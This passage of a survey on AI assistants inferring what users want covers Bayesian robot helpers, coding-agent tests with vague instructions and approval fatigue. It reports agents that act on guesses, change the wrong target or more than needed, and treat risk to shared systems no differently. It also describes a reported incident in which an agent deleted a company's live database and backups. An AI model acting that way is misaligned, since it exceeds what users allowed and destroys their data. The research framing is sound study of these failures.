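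A good teacher also has to know what the robot currently believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues model a person who estimates this by keeping a set of guesses about the robot's belief and giving more weight to those that best predict its actions. They report that their method achieved better alignment than three standard methods in two test scenarios, as long as the person's choices were not too random.

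### Reading a request in context

People rarely say everything they want. *Pragmatic inference* means interpreting an instruction by considering what the speaker is trying to do and what else she could have said. For example, if she says "delete the March drafts", she probably wants to keep the others, because otherwise she could have said "delete the drafts".

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues built an assistant that makes such inferences explicitly. In one of their test tasks, a person and a robot move around a grid where keys open doors of the same colour. The person wants one of four gems, and the robot has to work out which.

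Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume the human plans for both herself and the robot. She acts on her part of the plan and sometimes mentions a few important steps from it. A language model estimates how likely she is to describe those steps in particular words. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to her movements and words together.

In one problem, the person asks for the red key when there are three red keys. The robot infers that she wants the one that gets her to the yellow gem. To see how such an inference works, suppose the four gems are equally likely at first and the probabilities are as follows:

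| Gem | Help she needs | Probability of her movements | Probability of her request | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | red key 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Green | red key 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Blue | blue key | 0.4 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Red | none | 0.1 | 0.01 | under 1% |

Her movements alone would leave yellow and blue equally likely, and her words alone would leave yellow and green equally likely. Together they make yellow the most likely, so the robot fetches key 2. A robot that considered only the literal request might bring any red key.

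The robot also shouldn't treat its own actions as evidence of what the person wants. If it used her joint plan to explain its own actions as well as hers, it might conclude from having stood still that she didn't need help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the robot's belief using only what she does and says.

When the robot is still uncertain about the person's goal, it minimizes the expected cost of reaching it. In another problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The robot chooses the one that gives access to both the blue and the green gem, because that helps her whichever gem she wants.

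On 30 problems of this kind, the robot gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only her words and 0.31 when it used only her movements. A hundred human participants averaged 0.67. GPT-4V, a leading general-purpose model at the time, reached 0.29, though later models may well do better. The full method also outperformed both partial versions on 25 household problems, such as setting a table.

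Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems themselves and used a simulated person when they measured how much the robot helped. Their program also lists every goal it considers, which would be impossible for most office work. It acts sensibly when it is uncertain, but it can't ask questions.

### What coding agents do with vague instructions

Language-model agents can ask questions in ordinary words, but they don't always ask when they should. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. For each task they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, keeping the files and the correct action the same. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and whether a mistake would affect a shared system.

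The agents ran without human approval of their actions. A program compared the files and services before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to. When an agent took no action, a language model classified its final message. The results covered five combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands:

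| Harness and model | Correct action only | Wrong target or too broad | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In the remaining runs, the agents mostly stopped after an analysis or a trial run, and they rarely refused outright. In between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, the agents went beyond what the user wanted.

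Agents did worst when the target was unclear. Their actions were fully correct 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% of the time when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects. The low figure partly reflects the design of the test, because an agent that guesses among several objects will usually be wrong. Still, when the target was unclear, the most cautious combination acted in 36.4% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 81.3%.

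The agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed expected rewards would respond much more strongly to the possible damage. If the right action gains 10 and the wrong one loses 20, it should be at least 67% sure before acting without asking. If the wrong action loses 1,000, it should be at least 99% sure.

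Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models in simplified environments, and each task had only one action that counted as correct. The exact rates may not hold for stronger models or everyday use. The differences between instructions are more reliable evidence, because only the wording changed.

Other tests give agents a dedicated tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested each of three models on 100 underspecified versions of tasks from *TheAgentCompany*, a set of office tasks in a simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, by which time an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

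*LHAW* (2026) removes information from complete instructions and lets a simulated user who has the original version answer the agent's questions. Researchers can then measure how much each answer improves the result, which they can't tell from how often the agent asks. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares combinations of models and harnesses on 48 tasks and finds that the same change to a harness can improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

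### When the user approves almost everything

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, but users may stop reading the requests. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic gave this approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode with fewer prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests may be harmless. But if users approve nearly everything without reading it, their approval is weak evidence of what they want. Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. An agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups. The user meant the task to cover only the test system, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit.

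### Which systems actually infer an objective?

The robots in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' work and in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* infer an objective explicitly by keeping a probability for every goal on a list. A designer can inspect these probabilities to see why the robot chose an action. AssistanceZero also predicts the objective explicitly and uses the prediction in its search. With the search switched off, however, its network chooses actions without using the prediction and helps just as much.

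The assistant in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* learns which response to each of the person's actions yields the most reward, without ever estimating θ. Its behavior can look the same as that of an assistant that does estimate θ.

The coding agents have no separate list of objectives with probabilities attached. Their networks may represent uncertainty about what the user wants, but these tests measured only behaviour. The agents asked more questions when the target was less clear, as if they were inferring an objective. Their indifference to possible damage doesn't fit that description, and neither does the effect of the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex may make it easier to ask.

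Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots through an assistance game. One language model would simulate a user with a hidden task, and another would judge from the task description whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask about anything the user had left out. They have not yet tested this, and it would need a simulated user that behaves like a real one. In Minecraft, the best simulated players depended on recordings of real people.
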